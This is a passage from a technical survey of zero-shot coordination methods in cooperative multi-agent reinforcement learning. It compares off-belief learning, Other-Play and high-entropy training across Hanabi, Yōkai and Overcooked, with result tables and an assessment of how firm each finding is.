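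It matters that Alice treats only the past as random. An older approach, cognitive hierarchies, first trains an agent to do its best with a partner who always plays at random. Alice then expects Bob to guess at random even after he has seen the pet, so she bails out, as the agents did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. High-entropy training fails for a similar reason when revealing the pet carries an 8-point penalty. Off-belief learning should succeed in that version if T is small, because Alice expects Bob to name the pet correctly and so compares 2 points for revealing it with 1 for bailing out.

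### Building one level on another

A designer can repeat the procedure with π₁ as the new reference policy to get level 2, then repeat it again to get level 3. Each new level's self-play score can fall below the previous level's by at most t × T / e, where t is the maximum number of moves in a game and e is about 2.72.

In Hanabi, a level-1 player takes hints literally. A level-2 player assumes that a hint came from someone trying to share useful facts. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the level-2 player infers that the partner can probably see a reason against it. Level-1 players also tend to name a card's colour first in some situations and its rank first in others, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a safe card to play. The next belief model learns this pattern, and level-2 players start to draw conclusions from it. Conventions return this way,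 but they come from the level below and ultimately from the rules. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the levels as a scale for measuring conventions.

In practice, errors can build up. In Cat and Dog, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels, although in theory they should agree. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that rarely came up in training. For example, once Alice has learned to reveal the pet, the next level has few examples of her using the light.

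### Where the method uses the rules

Off-belief learning doesn't need a list of symmetries, but it relies on the rules in other ways. In Hanabi, the belief model has to learn how likely each hand is, which depends on the make-up of the deck. It can ignore almost everything else because the player's own hand is the only thing missing from a complete description of the game. The program must then be able to start a game from any state the belief model generates. On a real street, the hidden facts include other drivers' intentions and anyone standing behind a parked van. A designer would have to know which hidden facts to predict and be able to simulate what happens next.

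The method also benefits from Hanabi's rule that hints must be true, because the partner learns something even from a random hint. No such rule governs Alice's light. Brake lights resemble Hanabi hints because pressing the brake pedal switches them on. An indicator is more like Alice's light, since a driver can switch it on and then go straight ahead. A level-1 agent that started from random driving would ignore indicators. In theory, higher levels would ignore them too, because drivers at the level below would have no reason to use them in any particular way. A designer could fix this by choosing a reference policy that signals as the traffic code prescribes, but all designers would then have to choose the same one.

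The uniqueness proof does not help designers who assume different rules. Imagine that Carol wrongly thinks Alice's light works like a Hanabi hint, so that it can be on only for a cat and off only for a dog. In her simulator, P(on | dog) is 0, so Bob can identify the pet from the light, and her agents score 10 by signaling. Dan has the rules right, and his agents score 7 by revealing the pet. In each designer's simulator, separately trained agents cooperate perfectly. But in the real game, Carol's Alice signals to Dan's Bob, who bails out for 1 point. With the roles reversed, Dan's Alice reveals the pet and Carol's Bob names it, for 7 points. The average is 4, and neither designer could have foreseen this by running more cross-play tests in their own simulator.

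### What off-belief learning achieved in Hanabi

In 2021, Hu and colleagues reported these average scores for two-player games. The human proxy is a network that learned to imitate people from 240,954 games on the website Board Game Arena.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
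| OBL, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents scored almost 21 points without any conventions. They knew both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. Higher-level agents played fewer such cards and relied more on what they inferred from their partners' choices.

High-entropy training has since reached higher cross-play scores than off-belief learning with less training time. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 240 hours on one graphics processor to train six levels of off-belief learning for two players, and a little over 40 hours to train a high-entropy agent. High-entropy training also works with a simpler simulator, which only has to play games from the beginning. But its theorem also compares training runs on the same problem.

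### Giving each agent a different version of the problem

*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar and colleagues' 2024 paper, turns the objection into a training problem. The true task E\* is drawn from a distribution P(E). Agent A receives an imperfect copy, E_A, drawn from a noise model P_A(E_A | E\*), and agent B receives another, E_B, from its own noise model. The agents must cooperate in E\*, which neither has seen. The task distribution and both noise models are common knowledge, but neither agent knows which copy the other received.

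The paper converts this into an ordinary Dec-POMDP. The true task E\* becomes part of the hidden state, so each state s becomes a pair (s, E\*), and E\* stays fixed for the whole game. Each agent's observations include its imperfect copy of the task. Uncertainty about the rules is then uncertainty about the state, which existing methods can handle.

Anwar and colleagues tried this in four small environments of their own. Hanabi was not among them.

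| Environment | Task | What agents may see wrongly or not know |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot levers | Pull the same one of three levers | The levers' rewards |
| Repeated levers | The same for 16 rounds, seeing the partner's last pull | The levers' rewards |
| Coordinated exploration | Find mines on an 8 × 8 grid and work them together | The mines' rewards and the partner's speed |
| SyncSight | Stand on matching squares on either side of a barrier and guess each other's secret token | The squares' rewards and how far the partner can see |

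The one-shot lever game shows how much harm the noise can do. Each lever's true reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the team loses 2 points if the players pull different levers. If both see the true rewards, they pull the best lever and average about 6.7 points. If each instead sees the rewards with independent errors of standard deviation 5, their readings of a lever have a correlation of only 4 / (4 + 25), or 0.14. When each then pulls the lever that looks best, they match about 38% of the time, barely more often than if they picked at random. They also can't agree in advance to pull lever 1, because the levers are interchangeable.

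For the lever games, Anwar and colleagues applied Other-Play to the enlarged problem. For the other games, they first trained a varied population of partners, then trained an agent to work with all of them, with extra practice on the most difficult ones. The agents learned well only if training began without noise and added it gradually. A broader form of training also varied the noise models. In the lever games, for example, the standard deviation of each player's errors was drawn from between 0 and 5.

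Self-play agents generally coordinated poorly with separately trained partners. Agents trained with one fixed noise model did well with partners who had the same noise model. But if one partner had a clearer view than the other, the pair did only as well as if both had the worse view. Broader training fixed this in the repeated lever game. A player who saw the true rewards and one whose errors had a standard deviation of 5 did about as well together as two players with perfect views, because the poorly informed player can watch which lever the other pulls and follow. Players can't do this in the one-shot game, and broader training made little difference there.

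Anwar and colleagues' solution still relies on common knowledge, now of the possible tasks and errors. In the repeated lever game, they tested how exact this knowledge has to be. Agents still coordinated well when they had only a rough idea of how noisy their partner's view was, and when they had trained on a uniform distribution of rewards instead of the true one. Giving broader training to only one of the two partners helped little, though. This is discouraging for work with people, who will not have had this training, although people may adapt in ways these agents did not. The paper includes no human partners, and its lever games are far simpler than Hanabi. A natural next test would be to train Hanabi agents on slightly different decks and have them play together with the real deck.

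### Other ways to deal with mismatched models

Some recent work varies the task during training but gives all partners the same version of it. Jha and colleagues train agents on many automatically generated kitchen layouts, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the layouts and the partners. It also trains the agent to predict the next state, which depends on what the partner does and on how the kitchen works. Such training can prepare an agent for an unfamiliar kitchen, but it does not directly prepare the agent for a partner with different beliefs about what the kitchen contains.

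Agents could also try to settle their differences while they work. Lee, Sathish and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that agreement reached in training is enough when conditions stay the same or agents depend little on each other, but not when a team has to realign after a change. For warehouse robots and cloud computing, they propose a coordinator that sees the whole system and sends occasional high-level signals. This makes sense where one operator already monitors everything, but strangers on a road have no such coordinator. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that swapping estimates is not always enough either, because two agents can go on disagreeing if the exchange does not become common knowledge.

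Language models can react to the wording of a problem as well as its content. Hayler and colleagues found that translating Cat and Dog into German, or calling the light "red" or "blue" instead of "on" or "off", changed how often some models revealed the pet, although the payoffs stayed the same. Two such agents could therefore play differently even if their rules were equivalent. Experiments with language models may also still partly assume that everyone knows the same rules. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), pairs of models sometimes know nothing about each other's identity, but it is always common knowledge who knows what.

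### Which real tasks have shared rules?

Communication protocols come closest to Hanabi. A published standard specifies which messages are legal and what each one means, and every developer can test software against it. A company that runs its own fleet of warehouse robots can give every supplier the same simulator, though it must update the simulator when the building or the work changes. The objection is weak in these cases as far as the rules go, but developers may still disagree about how often messages get lost or how much a delay matters.

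Traffic is a mixed case. The law settles which side of the road to drive on and what an indicator means, and drivers can reasonably expect each other to know this. Hayler and colleagues give the example of cars from different companies, Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, that have to coordinate on the same roads. The companies can all read the traffic code, but their cars may still have different sensors and make different predictions about what a pedestrian will do. The code also doesn't settle some situations, such as which of two cars should go first through a narrow passage.

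In the earthquake zone that Anwar and colleagues describe, the robots may share hardly any of the relevant facts in advance. They also compare their lever game to office work, such as product designers deciding which feature to build first or researchers choosing their next project. Everyone may understand the options and want the team to succeed, yet each person estimates the value of the options differently. An agent that joins such a team has to find out what its colleagues believe, because it can't work out the right choice from rules that everyone already knows. The repeated lever game suggests that it can do this only if it has time to watch them before a mistake becomes too harmful.

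## Do methods that solve Hanabi also solve another card game with hidden information?

High-entropy training, Other-Play and off-belief learning all do well in Hanabi, but they lost a large share of their points with unfamiliar partners in Yōkai, the card game in which Wolski and colleagues compared implementations of Other-Play. Ruhdorfer and colleagues introduced the Yōkai simulator in 2025 and used it to test the three methods in the 2026 version of their paper. The best method in Hanabi did not come first in Yōkai, though the exact order of the methods is less certain than the paper suggests. The test conditions were fairly easy because all the agents trained in the same simulator with the same rules, unlike robots in an earthquake zone.

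### How the game works

Julien Griffon designed Yōkai, a card game for two to four players with 16 cards in four colours. The main experiments use a smaller version for two players, with three cards in each of three colours. The nine cards start face down in a 3 × 3 square. The team wins by arranging them so that each colour forms a connected group, and the players may not talk.

On each turn, a player does three things:

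1. The player looks at two cards without showing them to anyone.
2. The player moves one card. All nine must still form a single connected shape afterwards.
3. The player either turns over a hint card or places a face-up hint card on one of the nine.

Of the four hint cards, one shows a single colour and three show two. A red-and-blue hint normally means that the card under it is red or blue, but the rules also let a player put it on a green card. Nobody can look at or move a card once it has a hint on it, so one misplaced hint can make the game unwinnable.

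The game ends after eight turns, when the team has turned over and placed all four hints. A player can also end it at the start of any turn. If a colour is still split up at that point, the team gets nothing. Otherwise it scores

S = 5 × (hints still face down) + 2 × (hints face up but not placed) + (correct hints) − (wrong hints)

A team that uses all its hints correctly and wins therefore scores 4. If it stops two turns earlier, with three correct hints placed and one still face down, it scores 8. But stopping early means relying more on the partner. Over eight turns, each player can look at eight of the nine cards and work out the last one. After six turns, each has looked at six at most and usually has to infer something from what the other player did.

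Suppose Bob knows that one card is blue. Alice looks at that card and a second one, then moves them next to each other. Bob can infer that the second card is also blue, but only if Alice groups cards by colour. If she has learned to start every game by putting a card in the top left corner, he will draw the wrong conclusion.

The table compares this version with two-player Hanabi.

| | Hanabi | Yōkai with nine cards |
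|---|---|---|
| **What a player can't see** | The player's own hand | Any card the player hasn't looked at |
| **Where the cards are** | In fixed slots | On a 9 × 9 grid, where they move |
| **Hints** | Always true | Often ambiguous, and may be false |
| **End of the game** | Set by the rules | Players can stop early |
| **Obvious symmetries** | Colour swaps | Colour swaps, rotations and mirror images |
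| **Possible moves** | 20 | 1,068 |

Yōkai removes some of the features that critics dislike in Hanabi but keeps others, including discrete moves, a fixed score, fully known rules and the lack of natural language.

### Two players and nine cards

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method. To separate coordination from memory, they gave the agents an aid that kept showing the colour of every card they had already looked at, even after it moved. They also had five people play 25 games without the aid. The table's last two columns show how often a pair stopped early in cross-play and how often it won when it did.

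| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Stopped early | Won after stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 35% | 50% |
| High-entropy training | 7.5 | 4.1 | 68% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 75% | 83% |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 56% | 76% |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 66% | 78% |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 61% | 75% |
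| People | – | 5.7 | 65% | 100% |

Agents trained by plain self-play lost almost four fifths of their points when they changed partners. With the partners they had trained with, they stopped early in 89% of games and won 92% of those. With new partners they stopped much less often, and they were wrong to stop half the time. So their problem was both that they became cautious and that they misjudged the board.

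A pair that plays to the end and wins gets 4 points, which is a useful benchmark. In a side experiment, agents with a deeper network learned never to stop early and scored a steady 4.0 in self-play. Ruhdorfer and colleagues don't report how these agents did with strangers. If they still scored 4.0 with strangers, they would beat every level of off-belief learning and roughly match high-entropy training. Players face a choice like Alice's in Cat and Dog, and the safe option here is to keep looking at cards.

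The human result is hard to interpret. People scored higher than any method did in cross-play, even though they had to remember the cards themselves. But each pair played a practice round and then five games together, so they could get used to each other, while the agents could not. The 25 games came from only five pairs, formed from the same five people. The standard error is 0.5 points, and people's lead over Other-Play is 0.9. A March 2026 preprint by Ruhdorfer and colleagues described the agents' self-play as "super-human", but the published version drops this claim and presents the human score only as a rough illustration.

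### Colours matter less than places

Other-Play needs a list of symmetries, and in Yōkai it is harder to know what to put on it. Ruhdorfer and colleagues used the six ways of swapping three colours and the four rotations of the board, which combine into 24 relabellings. They also tried each kind separately:

| Relabellings in training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Colours only | 7.6 | 2.1 |
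| Rotations only | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Colours and rotations | 6.6 | 4.8 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the rotations. Agents that can't rely on particular colours can still learn to gather the first colour they find in a particular corner, but a new partner may have learned to use a different corner. A designer who used only the colour swaps from Hanabi would have seen an excellent self-play score and discovered the problem only when the agents were paired with new partners.

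The full list still leaves a gap of 1.8 points. One possible reason is that it omits mirror images of the board, which are also symmetries, so the 24 relabellings would not remove a habit such as working clockwise around the cards. There may also be ties that no relabelling can break, like the choice between "repeat" and "switch" in Treutlein and colleagues' lever game.

Agents may also lack anything better to coordinate around, a problem raised in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In its simplest test, two players must pick the same card out of five. Relabelling stops them from always picking green but gives them no other basis for choosing. The shared-attention signal improved cross-play in that game and two others. Yōkai was not one of those games, but its players already see which cards their partner looks at and could in principle use this in a similar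 way.

### More players, more cards and no memory aid

With three players, agents trained with plain self-play scored 7.8 with their training partners and 0.2 with unfamiliar ones. Other-Play agents scored 3.0 and 1.2. Agents from high-entropy training scored 0.9 in both cases because they ended the game on the first move, before any player had looked at a card.

That is a bet that the cards were dealt with every colour already connected. Nine cards can show three colours in 1,680 arrangements, and every colour is connected in 60 of them, so the bet wins about 3.6% of the time. With three players, an immediate win is worth 25 points, so betting without playing averages 0.9 points. Other-Play scores only slightly more, at 1.2.

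The collapse of high-entropy training is partly due to how Ruhdorfer and colleagues chose the entropy coefficient. For three and four players, they report the lowest coefficient at which self-play and cross-play scores were equal. Agents can meet this condition by always ending the game immediately. A smaller coefficient might have given a higher cross-play score while leaving a gap between the two scores. Still, the result fits what Forkel and colleagues found in the two-player game, where closing the gap also ruined the agents' play.

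The harder versions are of little use for studying coordination because agents could not learn to play them even with their own training partners. With four players, no method scored more than 0.7 in self-play. Plain self-play scored 0.0 in the original 16-card game. Without the memory aid, Other-Play scored 0.0 with the usual network and 0.3 with one designed to remember more. Ruhdorfer and colleagues recommend using the nine-card game with the aid for now.

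### How firm is the reversed ranking?

In two-player Hanabi, high-entropy training ranks first, off-belief learning second and Other-Play last. In the two-player nine-card game, Other-Play ranks first, high-entropy training second and off-belief learning third. Ruhdorfer and colleagues take this change in ranking as a sign that apparent progress may be specific to one benchmark.

But Other-Play also had a raised entropy bonus in Yōkai. Its scores depend heavily on the size of the bonus:

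| Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.03 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Coordinating well with strangers depended on both the entropy bonus and Other-Play's relabellings. Agents trained with a coefficient of 0.01 played badly even with their training partners, probably because they had not explored enough of the game. Plain self-play used the same coefficient of 0.05 as the best Other-Play agents, but without the relabellings it scored only 1.6 with strangers.

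Other-Play therefore refers to different methods in the two rankings. Its Hanabi ranking is based on a score of 22.07 from 2020, which came from a different learning algorithm. A like-for-like comparison would need Hanabi agents trained with both the relabellings and a raised bonus. These agents would probably do about as well as high-entropy agents, since the bonus alone leaves hardly any gap to close in Hanabi. The games then differ in that a bigger bonus is nearly sufficient in Hanabi but not in Yōkai.

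Other-Play's lead over high-entropy training, 4.8 to 4.1, is also uncertain because the standard error on the second score is 0.8. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores in Yōkai tend to form several clusters, so a few unusual training runs can change the average considerably. In one of their implementations, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest. Forkel and colleagues point out that the usual way of calculating standard errors treats all pairings as independent, even though each run appears in many of them. Other-Play's score looks more secure, because Wolski and colleagues got nearly the same figure from 11 implementations.

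Off-belief learning clearly performs worse, but it isn't obvious why. As far as Ruhdorfer and colleagues know, no one had implemented it outside Hanabi before. A turn in Yōkai takes four steps in the simulator, so the program has to play out eight steps from each fictitious state, compared with two in Hanabi. This took so much memory that the team ran only 256 games in parallel instead of the usual 1,024.

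Hints are also less useful to the method at the start, because Yōkai lacks Hanabi's rule that hints must be true. A random reference policy places hints on cards regardless of colour, so a level-1 player can learn nothing from them. Yōkai's scoring rule should help at the next level, since level-1 players earn a point for each correct hint and lose one for each wrong one. The belief model did become much more accurate once it could learn from level-1 play, but cross-play scores hardly improved.

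At level 1, the gap between self-play and cross-play was only 0.07 points in Hanabi, but it was 1.7 points in Yōkai, where scores are much lower. This suggests that the trained agents poorly approximated the policy the theory describes, perhaps because of an inaccurate belief model or too little training. Ruhdorfer and colleagues leave the question open. A better implementation might make the method work in Yōkai, but for now a designer can't expect it to work in a new game just because it worked in Hanabi.

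No independent group produced any of these results. Foerster helped develop all three methods and co-authored both Yōkai studies. Forkel, lead author of the high-entropy paper, also co-authored both studies. They had little reason to make their own methods look bad, but a team with no stake in them or the new benchmark might have tuned those methods differently.

### Has self-play failed for the same reason?

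The case for the original diagnosis doesn't depend on which method came first. Plain self-play produced agents that played well with their training partners and badly with strangers, as it had in Hanabi. Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that the difficulty must be largely one of coordination, because agents that found the game too hard would also have done badly in self-play. The effect of randomly rotating each player's view supports their argument, since it should have been smaller if agents had not been using particular places on the board as signals.

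Ruhdorfer and colleagues also studied the agents with linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a fact from a neural network's internal activity. They fitted the probes to self-play games to predict the colour of the card at each position. The probes did better than chance on new self-play games but became less accurate when the agents played with unfamiliar partners. The researchers think the agents failed to maintain consistent beliefs about the board.

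The probes are weaker evidence than the scores. They were trained only on self-play, so they may decode an agent's activity less accurately in unfamiliar games even if the information is still there. They can miss information in self-play too. For cards an agent had not looked at, the probes beat chance only with Other-Play and off-belief learning. Yet high-entropy agents stopped early in 96% of their self-play games and won 99% of those, which would be hard without some idea of where the unseen cards belonged.

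Unfamiliar situations could also explain part of the fall in the scores themselves. A stranger may arrange the cards in a way that an agent never saw in training, and the agent may play badly even if neither partner uses a private code. Rotating the players' views doesn't rule this out, because it makes place-based codes useless but also shows each agent a wider range of boards. Either effect could have raised the cross-play score.

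## Did the methods carry over to Overcooked?

Two strangers can do badly at Yōkai because they misread each other's moves, or because they lead each other into positions that neither has practised. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen that rivals Hanabi as a test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Lack of practice seems to explain a good part of strangers' poor performance there. High-entropy training carried over from Hanabi to Overcooked, though perhaps for a different reason. Other-Play helped strangers little in kitchens with hidden information, where it should have helped most.

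### How the kitchen works

Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced the Overcooked benchmark, based on a popular video game, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two chefs move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it on a plate and carry it to a serving station. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, and they try to deliver as many soups as they can in a fixed time. Both chefs act at the same time, and at each step a chef can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. They can't share a square or swap places, so one chef can easily block the other.

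Most studies use the same five kitchens. In Cramped Room, either chef can do every job, and the main difficulty is staying out of each other's way. In Forced Coordination, the chefs are in separate areas and have to pass things across a counter. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop that they can walk round in either direction, and Counter Circuit is a larger kitchen. The fifth, Asymmetric Advantages, has turned out to be easy for strangers.

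Both chefs can see everything, so they don't need hints, but they do need to anticipate where the other will be in a moment. Gessler and colleagues point out that, in principle, each chef could look at the kitchen, work out all the best joint plans from there and start on one of them. They would fail only if their choices clashed immediately. The standard game also starts from the same position every time and involves no chance, so a pair can do well by memorising one long sequence of moves. Hanabi players can't do this, because the shuffle is different in every game.

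### Which methods went which way?

Two of the best-known methods in Overcooked did not come from Hanabi. Carroll and colleagues trained a program to imitate recorded human games, then trained an agent to score well with that program as its partner. The agent is a *best response* to the imitated humans, meaning it does as well as it can given how they play. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, a 2026 study that uses these recordings, lists 86 games across the five kitchens, far fewer than the 240,954 games used to build the human proxy in Hanabi.

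*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent without human records. Its method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, first trains several agents separately by self-play and saves copies of each at different stages of training. The early copies stand in for clumsy partners and the late ones for skilled partners. A new agent then trains with all of them. When either method does well with people, that is evidence about training with varied or human-like partners, but not about whether lessons from Hanabi carry over.

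Forkel and colleagues tested high-entropy training, a method from Hanabi, in the five standard Overcooked kitchens. Gessler and colleagues tested Other-Play, another Hanabi method, but only in new kitchens with hidden information. They expected off-belief learning to do well in some of those kitchens but did not test it. It would have little to offer in the standard kitchens, because a chef who can see everything has no hidden facts to infer from the partner's past moves.

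### Failing without a convention

Gessler and colleagues' main claim is that strangers in the standard kitchens fail mostly because they encountered too narrow a range of situations in training, which is called poor *state coverage*. They illustrate this problem with the Button Game, a variant of Cat and Dog.

Alice again sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She has N buttons, numbered from 0, and he sees a row of 2N light bulbs. If she presses button a, the bulb that lights up is

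bulb = 2a + (0 for a cat, 1 for a dog)

An even number therefore always means a cat and an odd number always means a dog, whichever button Alice presses. The scoring is unchanged. Alice can't mislead Bob, so they don't need to agree on anything.

Agents trained by self-play nevertheless failed with strangers. If one Alice settles on button 3, her Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7 and learns what those two mean. When he meets an Alice who prefers button 0, bulb 0 or 1 lights up, and he has never practiced with either. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs this way, and all the agents did well with their own partners but not with agents from other pairs. The researchers then trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. He saw every bulb and got a perfect score with everyone.

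The same remedy would not work in Cat and Dog, where practising with a random Alice teaches Bob only that the light is useless. Only Cat and Dog has a coordination problem, though both games can produce high scores in self-play and low scores in cross-play.

### Adding unfamiliar starting states

To find out which game the kitchens resemble, Gessler and colleagues changed where training games begin:

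1. Ten agents play together in every possible pairing.
2. The program saves every tenth situation from these games.
3. Each agent then trains by self-play as usual, except that each game starts from a randomly chosen saved situation.
4. The whole process repeats ten times, with no more training in total than before.

The agents thus see the kinds of mess that strangers leave behind, but they never train with a stranger. If private conventions were the whole problem, this should not help much. The results, averaged over 500 games per pairing, were as follows:

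| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: SP / XP | Gap | With added states: SP / XP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

Two of the kitchens already had almost no gap. In the other three, some pairs of agents that had not trained together failed completely under ordinary self-play, but none did after the change. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is not a suitable benchmark for zero-shot coordination, because agents can do well in it by becoming robust rather than by learning to coordinate.

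That fits Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank by 87%. It shrank by 58% in Counter Circuit and by only 40% in Coordination Ring. Cross-play scores in Coordination Ring more than doubled, but self-play scores rose too. Some agents found a more efficient strategy worth about 300 points, while others stayed at roughly their old level. This unequal skill probably doesn't explain all of the remaining gap. If every mixed pair scored only as well as its weaker member did in self-play, the average would be roughly 240, but it was 198.

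Chefs can also follow either of two conventions on the ring, clockwise or anticlockwise, and two who choose differently will meet head-on. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* examined eight separately trained agents in this kitchen and found that they split on which direction to take. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner, some agents went up, to start a clockwise lap, and others went right.

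Another weakness of the experiment is that the saved situations came from games between the same ten agents that later took the test, so each agent had practised from positions created by the agents it would later be paired with. This practice might help less with an eleventh agent or a person. Practising from each other's positions may also have made the ten agents more alike. Keeping a few agents out of the first step and using them only in the test would settle both questions.

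Some informal evidence suggests that people cause the same kind of trouble. Carroll and colleagues put their trained agents on a public website. Gessler and colleagues found that in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, a person can make these agents fail by leaving plates on several counters. The agents then stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down, although they are able to do every step the next soup requires. Gessler and colleagues' own self-play agents scored only two points lower in Cramped Room with partners they hadn't trained with. If those agents are equally fragile, which nobody has reported checking, a tiny cross-play gap would not guarantee that an agent can handle a person who leaves plates on the counters.

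### When practice can replace a convention

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, provide a second set of measurements for four of the kitchens. Their own method, state blocking, makes unusual partners on purpose. It picks a situation from earlier games and fines a partner for getting close to it, so the partner has to find another way to make soup. The main agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners, and pays no fines. As training goes on, the program stops blocking situations that a cook can't do without, such as picking up a plate. Each cell gives self-play, then cross-play:

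| Kitchen | Plain self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |

Plain self-play did much worse with strangers here than in Gessler and colleagues' experiment, even though both teams used independent PPO. Strangers averaged 10 points in Forced Coordination, compared with 138 in the earlier experiment, and Cramped Room now had a gap of 66. As in Hanabi, the size of the gap to be explained by coverage depends heavily on the implementation. Fictitious Co-Play has almost no gap, but its agents are mediocre with every partner. State blocking has the highest cross-play score in every row, though Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment.

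They also tested a task where poor coordination is harder to attribute to lack of practice. Four agents start in the middle of a 5 × 5 grid, and each must reach a different goal. They can see everything, and there are 24 equally good ways to divide up the goals. Plain self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners but 77 with strangers. With strangers, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 236 and state-blocking agents scored 957.

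This is a convention problem, so conventions can matter even when players see everything. Yet a form of practice almost solved it. An agent that has worked with partners who head for different goals can learn to watch them and take whichever goal is left. In such a task, a partner's unfamiliar convention puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, and the agent can recover if it notices in time. Bob can't recover this way in Cat and Dog, because he sees one light and must then guess. Whether broader practice can make up for the lack of a shared convention therefore depends on how much a partner's behaviour reveals before it is too late to recover from a mistake. Hanabi is in between, because players see every move their partner makes, but three misplayed cards end the game with a score of zero.

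### A bigger entropy bonus in the kitchen

High-entropy training worked well in Overcooked. Forkel and colleagues trained 48 agents at each entropy coefficient, then had them always take their most likely action. As the coefficient increased, the cross-play score approached the self-play score. In some layouts, cross-play kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, ten times the best value for two-player Hanabi. The earlier Overcooked work they knew of had used at most 0.1, and sometimes as little as 0.005. This is the clearest case of a method that did well in Hanabi also working in a very different game, although the coefficient needed adjusting.

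Forkel and colleagues give the same explanation as they do for Hanabi, that a large bonus stops separate training runs from settling arbitrary choices differently. But the bonus also makes agents act at random more often. A chef who does this leaves plates in odd places and stands in doorways, and the partner gets used to it. The bonus may therefore work by exposing agents to a wider range of states, much as the added starting states do.

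The Button Game shows that the same bonus can serve both purposes. Once Bob can read every bulb, all buttons are equally good, so an Alice with an entropy bonus ends up pressing them equally often. This gives Bob practice reading every bulb. High-entropy training should therefore solve a game that has no convention to get wrong.

In some kitchens, a larger bonus also raised the self-play score of agents that take their most likely action, which favours coverage as the explanation. Wider exploration could have this effect because an agent that tries more things may find a better way to cook. Removing arbitrary conventions shouldn't, since they do no harm between partners who share them. The starting states that Gessler and colleagues added likewise raised self-play scores in two of the three difficult kitchens.

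An easy, direct test would be to take situations from games between strangers and have agents continue from them with their usual training partners. If low-entropy agents do badly and high-entropy agents don't, the entropy bonus is helping through coverage. If both do well, and low-entropy agents fail only when a stranger takes over, conventions are the better explanation.

### Hiding the recipe

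Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to add real coordination problems to Overcooked. Chefs see only the squares near them. The game has several ingredients and picks a recipe at random, and only a chef near a particular block can see the recipe. A correct delivery earns 20 points, and the designer can choose to deduct 20 for a wrong one. OvercookedV2 is also more flexible than Hanabi, since a designer can create a new kitchen layout to study one problem at a time.

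They designed three kinds of kitchen, each in a simple and a more complex version:

- **Grounded Coordination** turns Cat and Dog into a cooking task. One chef sees the recipe and the other cooks. The first can press a button that shows the recipe to the second, but this costs points.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation** has no such button. The chefs get a signal when a delivery is correct, so they have to build a code by trial and error while they play.
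- **Demo Cook** has neither a button nor a signal. A chef has to infer the recipe from what the other puts in the pot.

Ten agents per method played in every pairing. Plain self-play agents scored between 145 and 194 with their training partners. The table shows their average scores with partners they had not trained with, and the averages for three other methods.

| Kitchen | Plain self-play | Added starting states | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
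|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Other-Play beat plain self-play in all six kitchens. But a pair of chefs who did nothing would score 0, so its advantage in the first four kitchens came mostly from losing fewer points for serving the wrong dish. Scores also vary widely from pair to pair, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. In both Grounded Coordination kitchens, Other-Play agents still scored over 120 with their training partners. They had evidently learned to cook and to pass on the recipe, but in a way that unfamiliar partners could not follow.

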